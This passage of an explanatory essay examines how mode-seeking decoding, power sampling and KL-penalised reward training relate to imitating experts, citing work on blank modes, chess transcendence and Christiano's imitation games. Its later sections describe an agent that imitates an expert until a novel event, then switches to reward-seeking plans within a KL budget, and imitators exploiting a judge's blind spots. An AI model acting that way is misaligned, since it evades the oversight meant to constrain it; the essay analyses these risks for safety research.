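The main obstacle was memory. A transformer, the standard design for language models, stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. The search follows one unfinished reply at a time and backs up when that reply's probability falls too low. Keeping a full set of results at every step would make memory use grow with the square of the depth, and some searches went hundreds of tokens deep. But from most points the search tries only one continuation, so the team stored just the newest token's results at each step and rebuilt the full set only when the search returned to try a second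 continuation. This made the search feasible on a single graphics processor.

| Model | Task | Blank modes | Average probability of a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| GPT-2 (345 million parameters), fine-tuned | Writing the last sentence of a story | 28.7% | 4 or 5 in 10,000 |
| LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 70.7% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
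| Alpaca | Following instructions | 16.0% | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| Guanaco | Following instructions | 7.7% | 2.5 in a million |

Instruction training made blank modes less common, but where the mode is still blank, returning it misrepresents the model even more. At these average probabilities, the density ratio of a blank is about 9,000 for LLaMA-7B and 400,000 for Guanaco.

The results fit the idea that a blank can be the most probable output because the good replies split the probability among themselves. The mode was blank more often for longer Chinese sentences, even though the probability of a blank fell slightly with length. It would have had to fall exponentially to offset the growing number of possible translations. Blank modes don't depend on length alone, however. Alpaca's mode is blank when the prompt asks for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University,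 but when the prompt asks for the Declaration of Independence, the mode is the first 151 tokens of the preamble.

It is less clear that the blanks came from the training data. Yoshida attributes the story model's blanks to model error, because its training stories were much cleaner than translation data, and suspects that they are left over from GPT-2's original training. Alpaca and Guanaco were also trained on full replies. The best evidence for contamination is that Alpaca's mode for 46 of the 1,000 prompts was a tag reading "nooutput", which appears 28 times in its 52,000 training examples. That is about one example in 1,900, so the tag can be more probable than any single reply whose wording involves eleven or more evenly balanced yes-or-no choices.

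Model error may also be greatest for open-ended questions. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that a model has more trouble learning next-token probabilities when many tokens are plausible. In the paper's simplified model, storing a uniform distribution over k tokens takes about k times as much capacity as storing a single certain token. Open-ended questions also have more good wordings, so finding bad modes on them doesn't show whether the number of wordings or the model's error is responsible.

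### The training objective as a rival explanation

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Neural Text deGeneration with Unlikelihood Training* that ordinary training causes models to give too much probability to repeated and common words. To correct this, they add a second loss, −log(1 − p(c)), for each earlier word c that isn't the true next word, where p(c) is the probability the model gives to c coming next. This loss is close to zero when p(c) is small and grows without limit as p(c) approaches 1. In a second stage, the model writes its own continuations, and the researchers apply the same kind of loss to phrases it repeats.

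Unlikelihood training greatly reduced repetition. With ordinary training on Wikipedia articles, 52% of the four-word sequences in the model's beam search continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. Using both stages of unlikelihood training cut the model's rate to 1.3%, while perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred this model's beam search output to that of the ordinarily trained model 82% of the time.

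This shows that the penalty works, but not that the usual objective caused the problem. Welleck and colleagues report that the model's most probable next word had appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. But log loss doesn't reward a model for overstating the chance of a repeat, and a perfect model could show the same gap, just as a perfect predictor of the 60% coin would guess heads every time.

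Unlikelihood training, by contrast, rewards a model for understating the probability of a repeat. Suppose an expert repeats a certain word half the time in some context and otherwise uses a new one. If the likelihood and unlikelihood terms have equal weight, the model minimises its expected loss by giving the repeat a probability of one third. This may improve the prose, but it predicts the expert less accurately. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) adds that the word-level penalty can raise the probability of irrelevant words.

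Other work traces repetition to the training data. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) reports that models trained on more repetitive text produce more repetitive text, and that hiding repeated words from the model's attention during training reduces the problem. On this account, unlikelihood training works because it penalises repetition in the data.

Even rare training examples can affect how a model behaves. In a toy navigation task in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), one training example in 1,000 repeatedly returned to the start. Under greedy decoding, the model's probability of returning then rose towards 1 as a loop went on, whereas without those examples it stayed roughly constant. If an ordinary sequence has a 50% chance of repeating each time, ten repetitions in a row raise the probability that the sequence is a looping example from one in 1,000 to roughly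 one in two.

The dispute is unresolved. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on the data with explanations based on network circuits that copy earlier text, and notes that nobody has measured how much architecture and model size contribute.

### Searching with the bad replies excluded

If a few fixed replies are more probable than the good ones, a search that excludes them should find good text. Yoshida and colleagues call this attribute-conditional search, which looks for the most probable reply among those with a chosen property, such as a certain length.

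They first ran exact searches at fixed lengths of up to 12 tokens, because searching for longer outputs took too much computation. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model's mode was blank. The model's most probable 12-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", which was about a fifth as probable as the blank. For ten randomly selected sentences with blank modes, eight of the 12-token outputs were grammatical, and the faults in the other two seemed to come mainly from the length limit. All thirty randomly selected story endings were grammatical and relevant.

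None of these translations or endings fell into a loop, though twelve tokens leave little room for one. Yoshida argues that beam search can get stuck in loops, but that a looping text is rarely the most probable complete text, because the model becomes less and less likely to end the reply as the repetition continues. These short searches can't test whether that holds for long replies.

For longer text, the team used beam search with help from a classifier, a second model that looks at an unfinished reply and estimates the chance that the finished one will have the desired property. The score for each unfinished reply is

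log p(text so far) + log p(finished reply has the property | text so far).

This follows from Bayes' rule. Applying the rule at every token produces a series of classifier terms that cancel, leaving only the latest term and a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The classifier lets the search plan ahead, whereas ordinary beam search often stopped mid-sentence when it had to end at a set length.

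Given a beam size of five and the length of the human translation, the guided search found the more probable translation for 62.5% of sentences, and ordinary beam search did so for 26.4%. The guided search also scored higher on BLEURT, a learned measure of meaning (63.9 against 59.9), while BLEU scores were almost equal. A working system would have no human translation to take the length from, so it would have to predict the right length.

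The team then applied the method to LLaMA-7B, which has no instruction training. Human raters preferred the guided replies for 55.0% of prompts and the ordinary beam search replies for 30.5%, and the rest were ties. This is encouraging, but ordinary beam search is a weak baseline for such a model, and the raters did not compare guided search with sampling. The team had also trained the classifier using a model that scores the general quality of replies, so the improvement may not come only from avoiding blanks and similar failures.

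An earlier version in Yoshida's thesis targeted those failures more directly. It used 500 labelled replies to train classifiers to detect incomplete replies and irrelevant text. Blank replies fell from 18.6% to zero, and replies that repeated the prompt fell from 29.0% to 4.8%. When the prompt asked for three restaurants in Chicago, ordinary beam search returned a blank reply, while the guided search named three restaurants.

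### Failures that nobody has listed

The method depends on someone knowing what to exclude. When Yoshida blocked blank replies in the exact search on LLaMA-7B, 17.2% of the new modes were the same fragment of LaTeX typesetting code. Yoshida considers whether the approach might mean patching "an endless sequence of failure modes", but finds the results at fixed lengths encouraging. Still, the list of exclusions might have to be long. By the earlier arithmetic, if good replies carry 40 bits of entropy, any fixed reply that occurs more than once in a trillion times could become the mode once the more common ones are excluded.

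A classifier might recognise failures that nobody has listed, if they resemble failures in its training data. But rare failures would seldom appear in that data. A random set of 14,000 replies has about a 1.4% chance of including a failure that occurs once in a million replies. Developers could instead run the search, label whatever bad replies it finds, retrain the classifier and repeat. This would expose rare failures much faster than sampling, but only on the questions the developers tried.

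Excluding a reply can also remove something the expert meant. An imitator that can never say "no comment" will answer questions that the expert would have declined, perhaps for good reason. In the code review, excluding blanks makes the genuine reply "Looks good" the mode, with a probability of 0.13. If the search excludes that too, all eighty detailed replies tie, so a slight preference for one wording could decide whether the engineer hears about the flaw. A complete answer can also be wrong. By Yoshida's definition, "Abraham Lincoln" is a complete answer to the question of who was the first US president.

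The density ratio suggests the search is riskier than the exclusions. Sampling from only the non-blank code reviews makes each of them about 1.09 times as likely as before, while searching for the most probable non-blank review gives "Looks good" a ratio of 8.3. With 40 bits of entropy, the ratio for search would still be about a trillion after the blank was excluded. If the expert's records contained one fixed, harmful reply at a rate of one in a billion and nobody had excluded it, sampling would return it about that often, but search might return it every time.

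Yoshida and colleagues also propose sampling with exclusions, but they concentrate on search because researchers have studied it less. They also expect that it should be easier to train a classifier to predict whether a reply will be blank than whether it will be factual. Search can also remove some faults that sampling reproduces. They imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. A perfect model's samples would contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 would contain none. The model's mode would have no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong.

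## The case that favouring probable answers improves on the experts

Favouring the mode can remove more than spelling mistakes. If experts make different mistakes but agree when they are correct, choosing the most common answer leaves out the mistakes, so an imitator can do better than the experts it imitates.

### Scattered and shared mistakes

Suppose chess experts find the right move in some position 40% of the time, and otherwise play one of six wrong moves, each 10% of the time. A model that predicts them perfectly gives each move the same probability. Sampling from the model at temperature 1 produces the right move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to about 73%, and always choosing the most probable move raises it to 100%.

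Now suppose that 45% of the experts make the same mistake, 40% find the right move, and 5% play each of three other wrong moves. Sampling is still right 40% of the time, but the mode is always wrong. Lowering the temperature helps at first because it makes the three rare mistakes less likely. The probability of the right move peaks at about 43%, near a temperature of 0.55, then falls towards zero as the common mistake becomes almost certain.

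Whether always playing the mode helps depends on how the experts go wrong, and the density ratio hardly distinguishes these two cases. The mode's ratio is 2.5 in the first and about 2.2 in the second. But if every wrong move does one unit of harm, always playing the mode cuts the expected harm from 0.6 to zero in the first case and raises it from 0.6 to 1 in the second.

### Chess players

The best-known demonstration of the effect is *Transcendence* (2024). Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say a model transcends its experts when it learns only to imitate them but earns a higher average score than the best of them. They first prove that plain sampling can't achieve this if every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. In that case, a perfect imitator's distribution is the average of the experts' distributions, so its score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed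 the highest.

Lowering the temperature can let a model exceed this limit. By the main theorem, a model beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would beat that expert by always choosing the most probable answer.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that this condition holds in two cases. In the first, a single expert picks at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise answers correctly. In the second, each expert is perfect in one speciality and guesses everywhere else. For example, with ten such experts, positions spread evenly over their specialities, and 20 possible moves of which one is right, each expert is right 14.5% of the time, and so is a sample from the imitator. But in every position one of the ten knows the answer, so the right move has a probability of 14.5% and each wrong move only 4.5%, which means the mode is always right. Both proofs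 assume unlimited training data and depend on the errors being random.

To test the theory, the team trained three small transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on Lichess chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models, called ChessFormers, learned to continue the written record of a game, but were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against weakened versions of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

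The team tried temperatures from 0.001 (almost greedy decoding) to 1.5. At 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. Moves did vary less in the datasets with higher rating caps, in positions that occurred often enough to measure. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only three datasets and leaves out most middlegame positions, which rarely recur. The two successful models also ended up at about the same level, so the third may instead have reached the limit of what a small model can learn without the board as input.

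The improvement came mostly from a minority of positions. The team analysed 100 games by the model capped at 1000, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The low temperature raised that chance from 37.8% to 39.95% on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is consistent with a weak player playing sensibly until one serious blunder. The model surpassed its players even though its move matched Stockfish's first choice only 29.6% of the time at the low temperature, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. The paper describes the effect as "just denoising of errors" and does not present it as evidence of new abstract reasoning.

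Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. However, those answers are short, and the test did not compare the models with human experts.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a larger effect when they made the experts' errors independent. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a random share of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who were each correct on 20% of the facts, a fine-tuned GPT-2 model answered over 80% of the questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. But they caution that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote won't always help.

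They also describe a way to surpass the experts without favouring the mode. Suppose two experts each know one of two subjects and are always wrong about the other, so each is right half the time across both. If each writes 90% of the text on the subject they know, a perfect imitator's samples are right 90% of the time. The imitator benefits because experts write more about what they know, and ancestral sampling keeps this benefit with a density ratio of 1.

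### Sampling in proportion to a power of the probability

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) apply a similar idea to longer replies, such as solutions to mathematics problems, which can take hundreds of tokens rather than the few characters of a chess move. They start from evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic check, mostly makes the model favour solutions to which it already assigned high probability. If so, a better sampling method might achieve the same gains without further training.

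Their method aims to choose each complete reply y in proportion to its probability raised to a power α:

π(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

The sum runs over all possible replies. Setting α to 1 gives ancestral sampling, and as α grows the choice approaches the mode. With α = 4, a reply that is twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as likely to be chosen.

This looks like sampling at a temperature of 1/α, but temperature acts on one token at a time. The two methods weigh a possible next token differently:

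- Temperature adds up the probabilities of all the replies that continue from the token, and raises the total to the power α.
- Power sampling raises the probability of each reply to the power α first, and then adds up the results.

Power sampling therefore prefers a token with one highly probable continuation to a token with many less probable ones. In the code review, where every warning starts with "There", the two methods give nearly opposite results for α = 4:

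| Reply | Ancestral sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 8% | 0.03% | 16.4% |
| "Looks good" | 12% | 0.16% | 83.2% |
| Detailed, flags a flaw | 60% | 98.6% | 0.24% |
| Detailed, approves | 20% | 1.2% | 0.08% |

Karan and Du see this preference as an advantage for reasoning. A wrong step in a proof may seem attractive at first but leave only improbable continuations, while a right step may lead to one solution to which the model assigns a high probability. Power sampling accounts for where a step leads, but it can't distinguish strong reasoning from a stock phrase, because both appear as a single reply with a high probability.

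Nobody can compute the sum over all possible replies, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the relative probabilities of two texts. Their version works as follows:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/α.
2. The algorithm picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The algorithm accepts the new version with probability min(1, A), where A = [p(new) / p(old)]^α × q(old | new) / q(new | old). Here q(new | old) is the probability that the rewriting step turns the old version into the new one. If the algorithm rejects the new version, it keeps the old one.
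4. After ten rounds of rewriting, the model adds the next block, and the process repeats until the reply ends.

The factor containing q corrects for versions that the rewriting step produces especially often. With enough rounds, the result would follow the power distribution exactly. With ten rounds per block, the method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on the mathematics problems.

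Karan and Du tested it on competition mathematics (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and multiple-choice science questions (GPQA). The accuracies for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, were:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
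| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. Lowering the temperature accounted for 68% to 77% of each gain, and the more elaborate power sampling added the rest. Its replies on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling, so it showed no sign of the short outputs that exact search produces.

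The only open-ended test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4-turbo judges replies to everyday requests. Power sampling scored highest for two models, while low-temperature sampling did slightly better for the third. This is some evidence that the benefit extends beyond checkable answers, but AlpacaEval measures which reply another language model prefers, not whether an expert's judgement was sound.

### Follow-up work in 2026

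Several teams have made power sampling faster. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, estimate how promising each next token's continuations are, and report a more than tenfold speed-up. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial replies in parallel and periodically copies the ones with the greatest weight. It matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, concentrate the rewriting where the model is uncertain, because the power distribution differs from the model's own mainly at those points.

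However, these methods probably don't succeed by sampling from the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the samplers don't get close to it with realistic amounts of computation. When they ran Power-SMC with 64 partial replies, the final set descended from only six distinct beginnings because of copying. A much simpler method did almost as well by generating 16 replies at a low temperature and regularly keeping the four most probable unfinished ones. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0% on MATH500, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

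Talwar and colleagues then trained models to follow the power distribution more faithfully. With an instruction-trained Qwen model, this gave the best results of any method they tried, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. With the base version, the replies became very short, and the team could not report a score. The faster samplers had avoided this failure because they did not follow the power distribution closely, much as beam search in translation usually failed to find the empty translation that the model rated most probable.

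The benefit also shrinks on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 2026) applied the original sampler to three base models. It scored 2.35 to 3.5 points higher than sampling at a temperature of 0.6 on MATH500, but showed no consistent gain on problems from AIME, a much harder mathematics competition. On the AIME problems, the share of replies without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Reinforcement learning gave clear gains on the same problems, which suggests that it does more than favour replies that were already likely under the base model.

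Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive exactly when a higher power helps. Let P be the probability that a sampled reply is correct. Let δ be the average log-probability of correct replies minus that of incorrect ones, where the averages are over replies sampled at the current α. Then

dP/dα = P (1 − P) δ

A small increase in α therefore raises accuracy if correct replies are more probable on average than incorrect ones, and lowers it if they are less probable. In the example where 45% of experts share a mistake, δ starts out positive, at about 0.43, because rare mistakes pull down the average for wrong moves. It turns negative when α reaches about 1.8, where accuracy peaks. In the code review, if the flaw is real, δ is about −1.2 from the start, so any increase in α makes a warning less likely.

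Xiao and colleagues also found that the best α varied between questions in the same test. Over 20 mathematics problems, using α = 4 throughout lowered accuracy by an average of 17 points compared with using the best of five values for each problem. A user wouldn't know which replies are correct, so Xiao and colleagues' method adjusts α by checking whether the more probable replies also agree with one another. It scored 81.4% on MATH500 with the model in the table above, but its final answer came from a vote over many samples, so the score isn't directly comparable with those for single replies. Agreement is a poor guide when the experts share a mistake, because the wrong answer would then attract the most agreement. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that concentrating on a model's existing answers can't correct the majority answer when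 it is wrong.

Favouring probable replies can even turn a correct majority vote into a wrong one. This can happen when the correct answer has several moderately probable derivations and a wrong answer has one very probable derivation. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, drew eight replies per question and compared an equal vote with one that weighted the replies as power sampling would. The weighting lowered scores in seven of nine combinations of model and test. In the worst case, it cut a small Nemotron model's score on olympiad mathematics from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% the model would have scored if the first of the eight replies had been taken regardless of probability.

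### What expert judgement would require

Most of these successes come from settings that suit the argument. A chess move is written only one way in the game record, so the votes for it can't split among wordings. Answers in mathematics and programming can be worded in many ways, but they can be checked, and Karan and Du chose α = 4 because it gave the best results. Nobody could tune α this way for a question such as whether a research plan is safe unless experts had already settled many similar questions reliably.

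For open-ended judgement, the rule must first count different wordings of a verdict together. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) proposes applying the power to the distribution over final answers instead of whole texts. In the code review, α = 4 would then raise the probability of a warning from 60% to about 92%. Someone must decide which replies give the same verdict, which is harder for a long review with several reservations than for a number.

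The right verdict must also be more common than any single wrong one. This is hard to satisfy in reviewing, because people who overlook a problem all give the same answer. Suppose careful reviewers notice and describe a subtle flaw only 40% of the time, and otherwise approve. Approval is then the most common verdict, so even a rule that added up the different wordings of each verdict would always approve. Sampling would flag the flaw 40% of the time, and at least one of five samples would flag it 92% of the time, which is useful if someone can check the warnings.

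Favouring probable answers cancels fewer mistakes when a model imitates only one person. The ChessFormers learned from many players, whose bad habits differed, whereas Christiano and colleagues' version of amplification imitates one human, H. Favouring H's most common answer could remove slips of attention, but the model would repeat H's settled misconceptions more consistently. When experts disagree because the evidence is unclear, a minority view is not an error to remove. If 60% of experts consider a plan safe and 40% don't, answering "safe" every time hides the disagreement.

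Finally, the average result would have to matter more than the rare bad one. A player's chess rating rises if they blunder less often, and a blunder loses at most one game. If the most probable move has a probability of 0.4 at each of 38 turns, always playing it makes that sequence of choices about 10¹⁵ times as likely as it would be if moves were sampled from the model (its density ratio). This does no harm in chess, but an overseer that approves dangerous code can do far more damage than one lost game, and we couldn't tell from a better average score whether such approvals had become rarer.

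## The case that the danger lies in optimising against the imitator

Beam search and power sampling both look for text that is highly probable under the model. A search can also look for something else, such as a high score from an automatic judge, while staying close to an imitator's predictions. Some alignment researchers therefore treat mode-seeking decoding as one instance of a wider problem. An imitator matches a person only roughly, and a strong search over its possible outputs tends to find ones that the person would never produce. If so, a better decoding rule removes only one cause of such outputs.

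### A robot that stacks blocks

In the Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot by example to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about three seconds in 95% of trials, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also let the pile collapse, and its failures look almost the same as the person's.

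The robot can't reproduce the quick successes, so it comes closest to imitating the person by failing every time. The person fails in 5% of trials but never stacks slowly. A judge who sees one trial, equally likely to come from the person or the robot, can identify its source at best 97.5% of the time if the robot always fails, and every time if it always stacks slowly.

Christiano also considers the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution is from another:

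KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(y) ln [Q(y) / P(y)]

This is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the outputs of Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the robot always fails, KL(robot ‖ human) is ln(1 / 0.05), or about 3.0 nats. If it stacks slowly with any probability q above zero, the divergence is infinite, because the sum includes q ln(q / 0). Even if the human stacked slowly once in a million trials, the robot with the lowest divergence would do so only about once in 50,000 trials and fail in the rest.

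The density ratio also favours failure. It is 20 for a robot that always fails and infinite for one that ever stacks slowly. An infinite ratio puts no limit on the harm that slow stacking might do, even though slow stacking is harmless and exactly what the trainer wants. Christiano observes that the right behaviour here is one the human never shows.

Text has the same problem. Suppose an imitator of the code reviewer can't write detailed reviews the way the expert does, but can copy the two short replies perfectly. By this measure, its best policy is to write "Looks good" 60% of the time and leave the reply blank the other 40%, which gives a divergence of 1.6 nats. If it ever gave an accurate warning in clumsy words that the expert would never use, the divergence would be infinite.

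Too little training data or too small a network, like a physical limitation, could prevent the imitator from matching the expert's behaviour. A measure that counted slow stacking as nearly the same as quick stacking would solve the robot's problem, but someone would have to supply it, and such a measure is hard to write for answers to open questions.

### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(robot ‖ human) averages over what the robot does, so it penalises the robot for doing things that the human rarely does. KL(human ‖ robot) averages over what the human does, so it penalises the robot for leaving out things that the human does. In the block example, KL(human ‖ robot) is infinite for every possible robot, because none can stack the blocks in three seconds, so it does not rank slow success above failure.

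*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the usual names for the two divergences. The forward divergence puts the target first and encourages the model to cover every kind of output the target produces. The reverse divergence puts the model first and lets it concentrate on one probable kind of output and ignore the others. Both are zero when the model matches its target exactly, so the choice between them matters only when it can't.

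Imitators normally learn by minimising the forward divergence, KL(expert ‖ model), because the expected log loss equals this divergence plus the expert's entropy. The reverse divergence, KL(model ‖ expert), is better suited to a rule that returns a single answer. If the rule always returns the reply y, its reverse divergence is −ln P(y), where P(y) is the expert's probability of giving that reply, so the mode is the closest single answer by this measure. In the code review, always replying "Looks good" gives a divergence of 2.1 nats, while always giving any one of the detailed warnings gives 4.6.

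*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a small example in which neither direction produces the desired result. A model writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a checker accepts the sequence if the first and last digits match. The model sees only the preceding digit, so it can't reliably make the last digit match the first. When Dymetman fitted it to the nine acceptable sequences in the forward direction, it passed the check only about 39% of the time, up from 35% before training. When Dymetman instead rewarded it for passing, with a weak reverse penalty for moving away from the original model, it passed almost every time, but 99.6% of its output was the single sequence 000.

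Similar behaviour appears in full-sized language models. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both divergences during training for reward and found that a heavier penalty on the reverse divergence shrank it much faster than the forward divergence. The trained model stayed within the range of the original model's behaviour but dropped much of it.

### Meeting halfway

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano responds to the block example by falling back on maximisation. For instance, a person could rate how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour, and the robot could be trained for high ratings. The robot could then stack the blocks slowly, but the training would also reward actions that exploit the rater's weaknesses. Another proposal from Christiano, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the human to behave in a way that the machine can copy. This avoids maximising anything about the outcome.

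The proposal is a game with three players. Hugh is a human, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is another AI system that sees their outputs and guesses who produced each one. Hugh must always complete the task, but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur. Arthur knows nothing about the task and tries to pass for Hugh. In the block example, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds. Arthur's best imitation would then be to stack the blocks slowly, with a divergence of zero.

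Christiano's argument that this works assumes Eva can learn to tell success from failure. Suppose Arthur still fails at the end of training. Hugh always succeeds, so Eva can tell them apart. Each would succeed in any way he could that Eva would attribute to the other, so the game gets stuck only when there is no way of doing the task that both can manage. This can be a severe limit. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the method can't teach Arthur to move at all.

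This setup is attractive for safety because only Hugh chooses actions for their effects in the world. Arthur is rewarded for passing as Hugh, and if Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, it will attribute that action to Arthur. In everyday use, the system would carry out most of Arthur's actions directly and call in Hugh for a few decisions, chosen at random or because something looked wrong.

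However, Arthur is still searching for outputs that get past Eva, and Eva is an imperfect judge of what Hugh would do. Christiano notes that experiments with similar two-player training show that the players' abilities need to stay roughly equal. Hugh also has to understand Eva's judgements well enough to imitate Arthur, which may require explanations from Eva or help from other AI systems.

Parts of this idea now work in practice. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains models to imitate particular users, with a large language model in Eva's role. Both automated and human judges found the resulting replies more human than those from models trained to maximise log-probability. But the paper warns that a simulator might learn to exploit the judge's blind spots instead of becoming more human.

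Robotics researchers have also tried adapting the teacher to the student. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024), the teacher is penalised for entering situations where its student can't match it. One teacher learned to open a drawer without blocking the student's camera. *RAIL* (2026) likewise adapts the teacher to students that see less than it does. Without such adaptation, a student's mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar situations from which it can't recover. These teachers are programs, though, and human experts may find it harder to change how they work without losing what made their judgement valuable.

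### Rewards and the KL penalty

Developers commonly train a language model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to make it earn more reward. To keep it from drifting too far, many of them subtract a penalty of β × KL(Q ‖ P), where Q is the new model, P is the original predictive model and β sets the strength of the penalty. With reward r(y), the ideal result is

Q(y) ∝ P(y) exp(r(y) / β)

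This formula connects reward-driven training with mode-seeking decoding. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) studies models that supply their own reward. If that reward is the reply's log-probability, the formula becomes power sampling, with P(y) raised to the power α = 1 + 1/β. When β is 1/3, α is 4, the value at which 83% of the code reviews came out as "Looks good".

With any other reward, the search favours replies that have a high reward and a small enough penalty. If it always produces replies from one class, while keeping their relative frequencies, the penalty is −ln of the class's total probability. Suppose the engineers rate each code review and prefer approvals. The expert approves 32% of the time, so the penalty for always approving is only 1.1 nats. A limit of 10 nats would let the search always produce any kind of reply that the imitator gives at least once in 22,000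 times.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the penalty protects even less than this suggests when P is an imitator. If P were the trusted person's true distribution, any finite budget would rule out whatever the person never does. But an imitator gives such actions some probability. If an expert never disables an alarm and the imitator predicts this with a probability of one in a thousand, the expert's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, but KL(agent ‖ expert) is infinite. Good training can make KL(expert ‖ imitator) small, but this doesn't limit how far an agent near the imitator can be from the expert.

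### Simple behaviour in new situations

Cohen and colleagues prove a result that suggests even a very careful imitator may give dangerous actions a non-negligible probability. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that begins with every possible program for predicting the expert. A program of length L bits gets a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler programs start with more weight, and programs that predict the expert's actions well gain weight. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

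Some events happen for the first time, such as a request to review code in a new programming language. For every program that has predicted the expert well, there is a variant with an extra instruction to do whatever earns the most reward once such a request arrives. The two have made identical predictions up to now, so past data cannot favour the original over the variant. The variant is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Summed over all programs, the variants hold at least about that share of the imitator's belief.

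An agent that follows the reward-seeking plan therefore pays at most Δ bits in KL divergence, however many actions the plan involves. In the theorem, Δ is the sum of four terms:

- the length of the shortest program that computes the reward
- the length of the shortest program that recognises the new event
- the length needed to specify a number that sets how much reward to aim for
- a constant for the code that searches over plans.

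The agent can imitate the expert without penalty until a suitable event occurs, and then switch to different behaviour. Extra training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The density ratio between the agent and the imitator is at most 2^Δ here, so the earlier bound on harm still holds. But the bound is of little use, because there is no limit on how much more likely the imitator may be than the expert to produce the plan.

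The size of Δ matters in practice. Even a compact planning program would probably take hundreds of bits, so a total budget of 20 nats (29 bits) would exclude it. But a penalty that allows 0.01 nats per token permits 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens. This is why Cohen and colleagues urge developers to consider the total divergence over an agent's lifetime, not the divergence per token.

Total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, would be a worse constraint than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent constrained by total variation distance raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward, even if the imitator is perfect.

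### The silent teacher

To see whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without instruction training, wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator that the teacher had to stay close to. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

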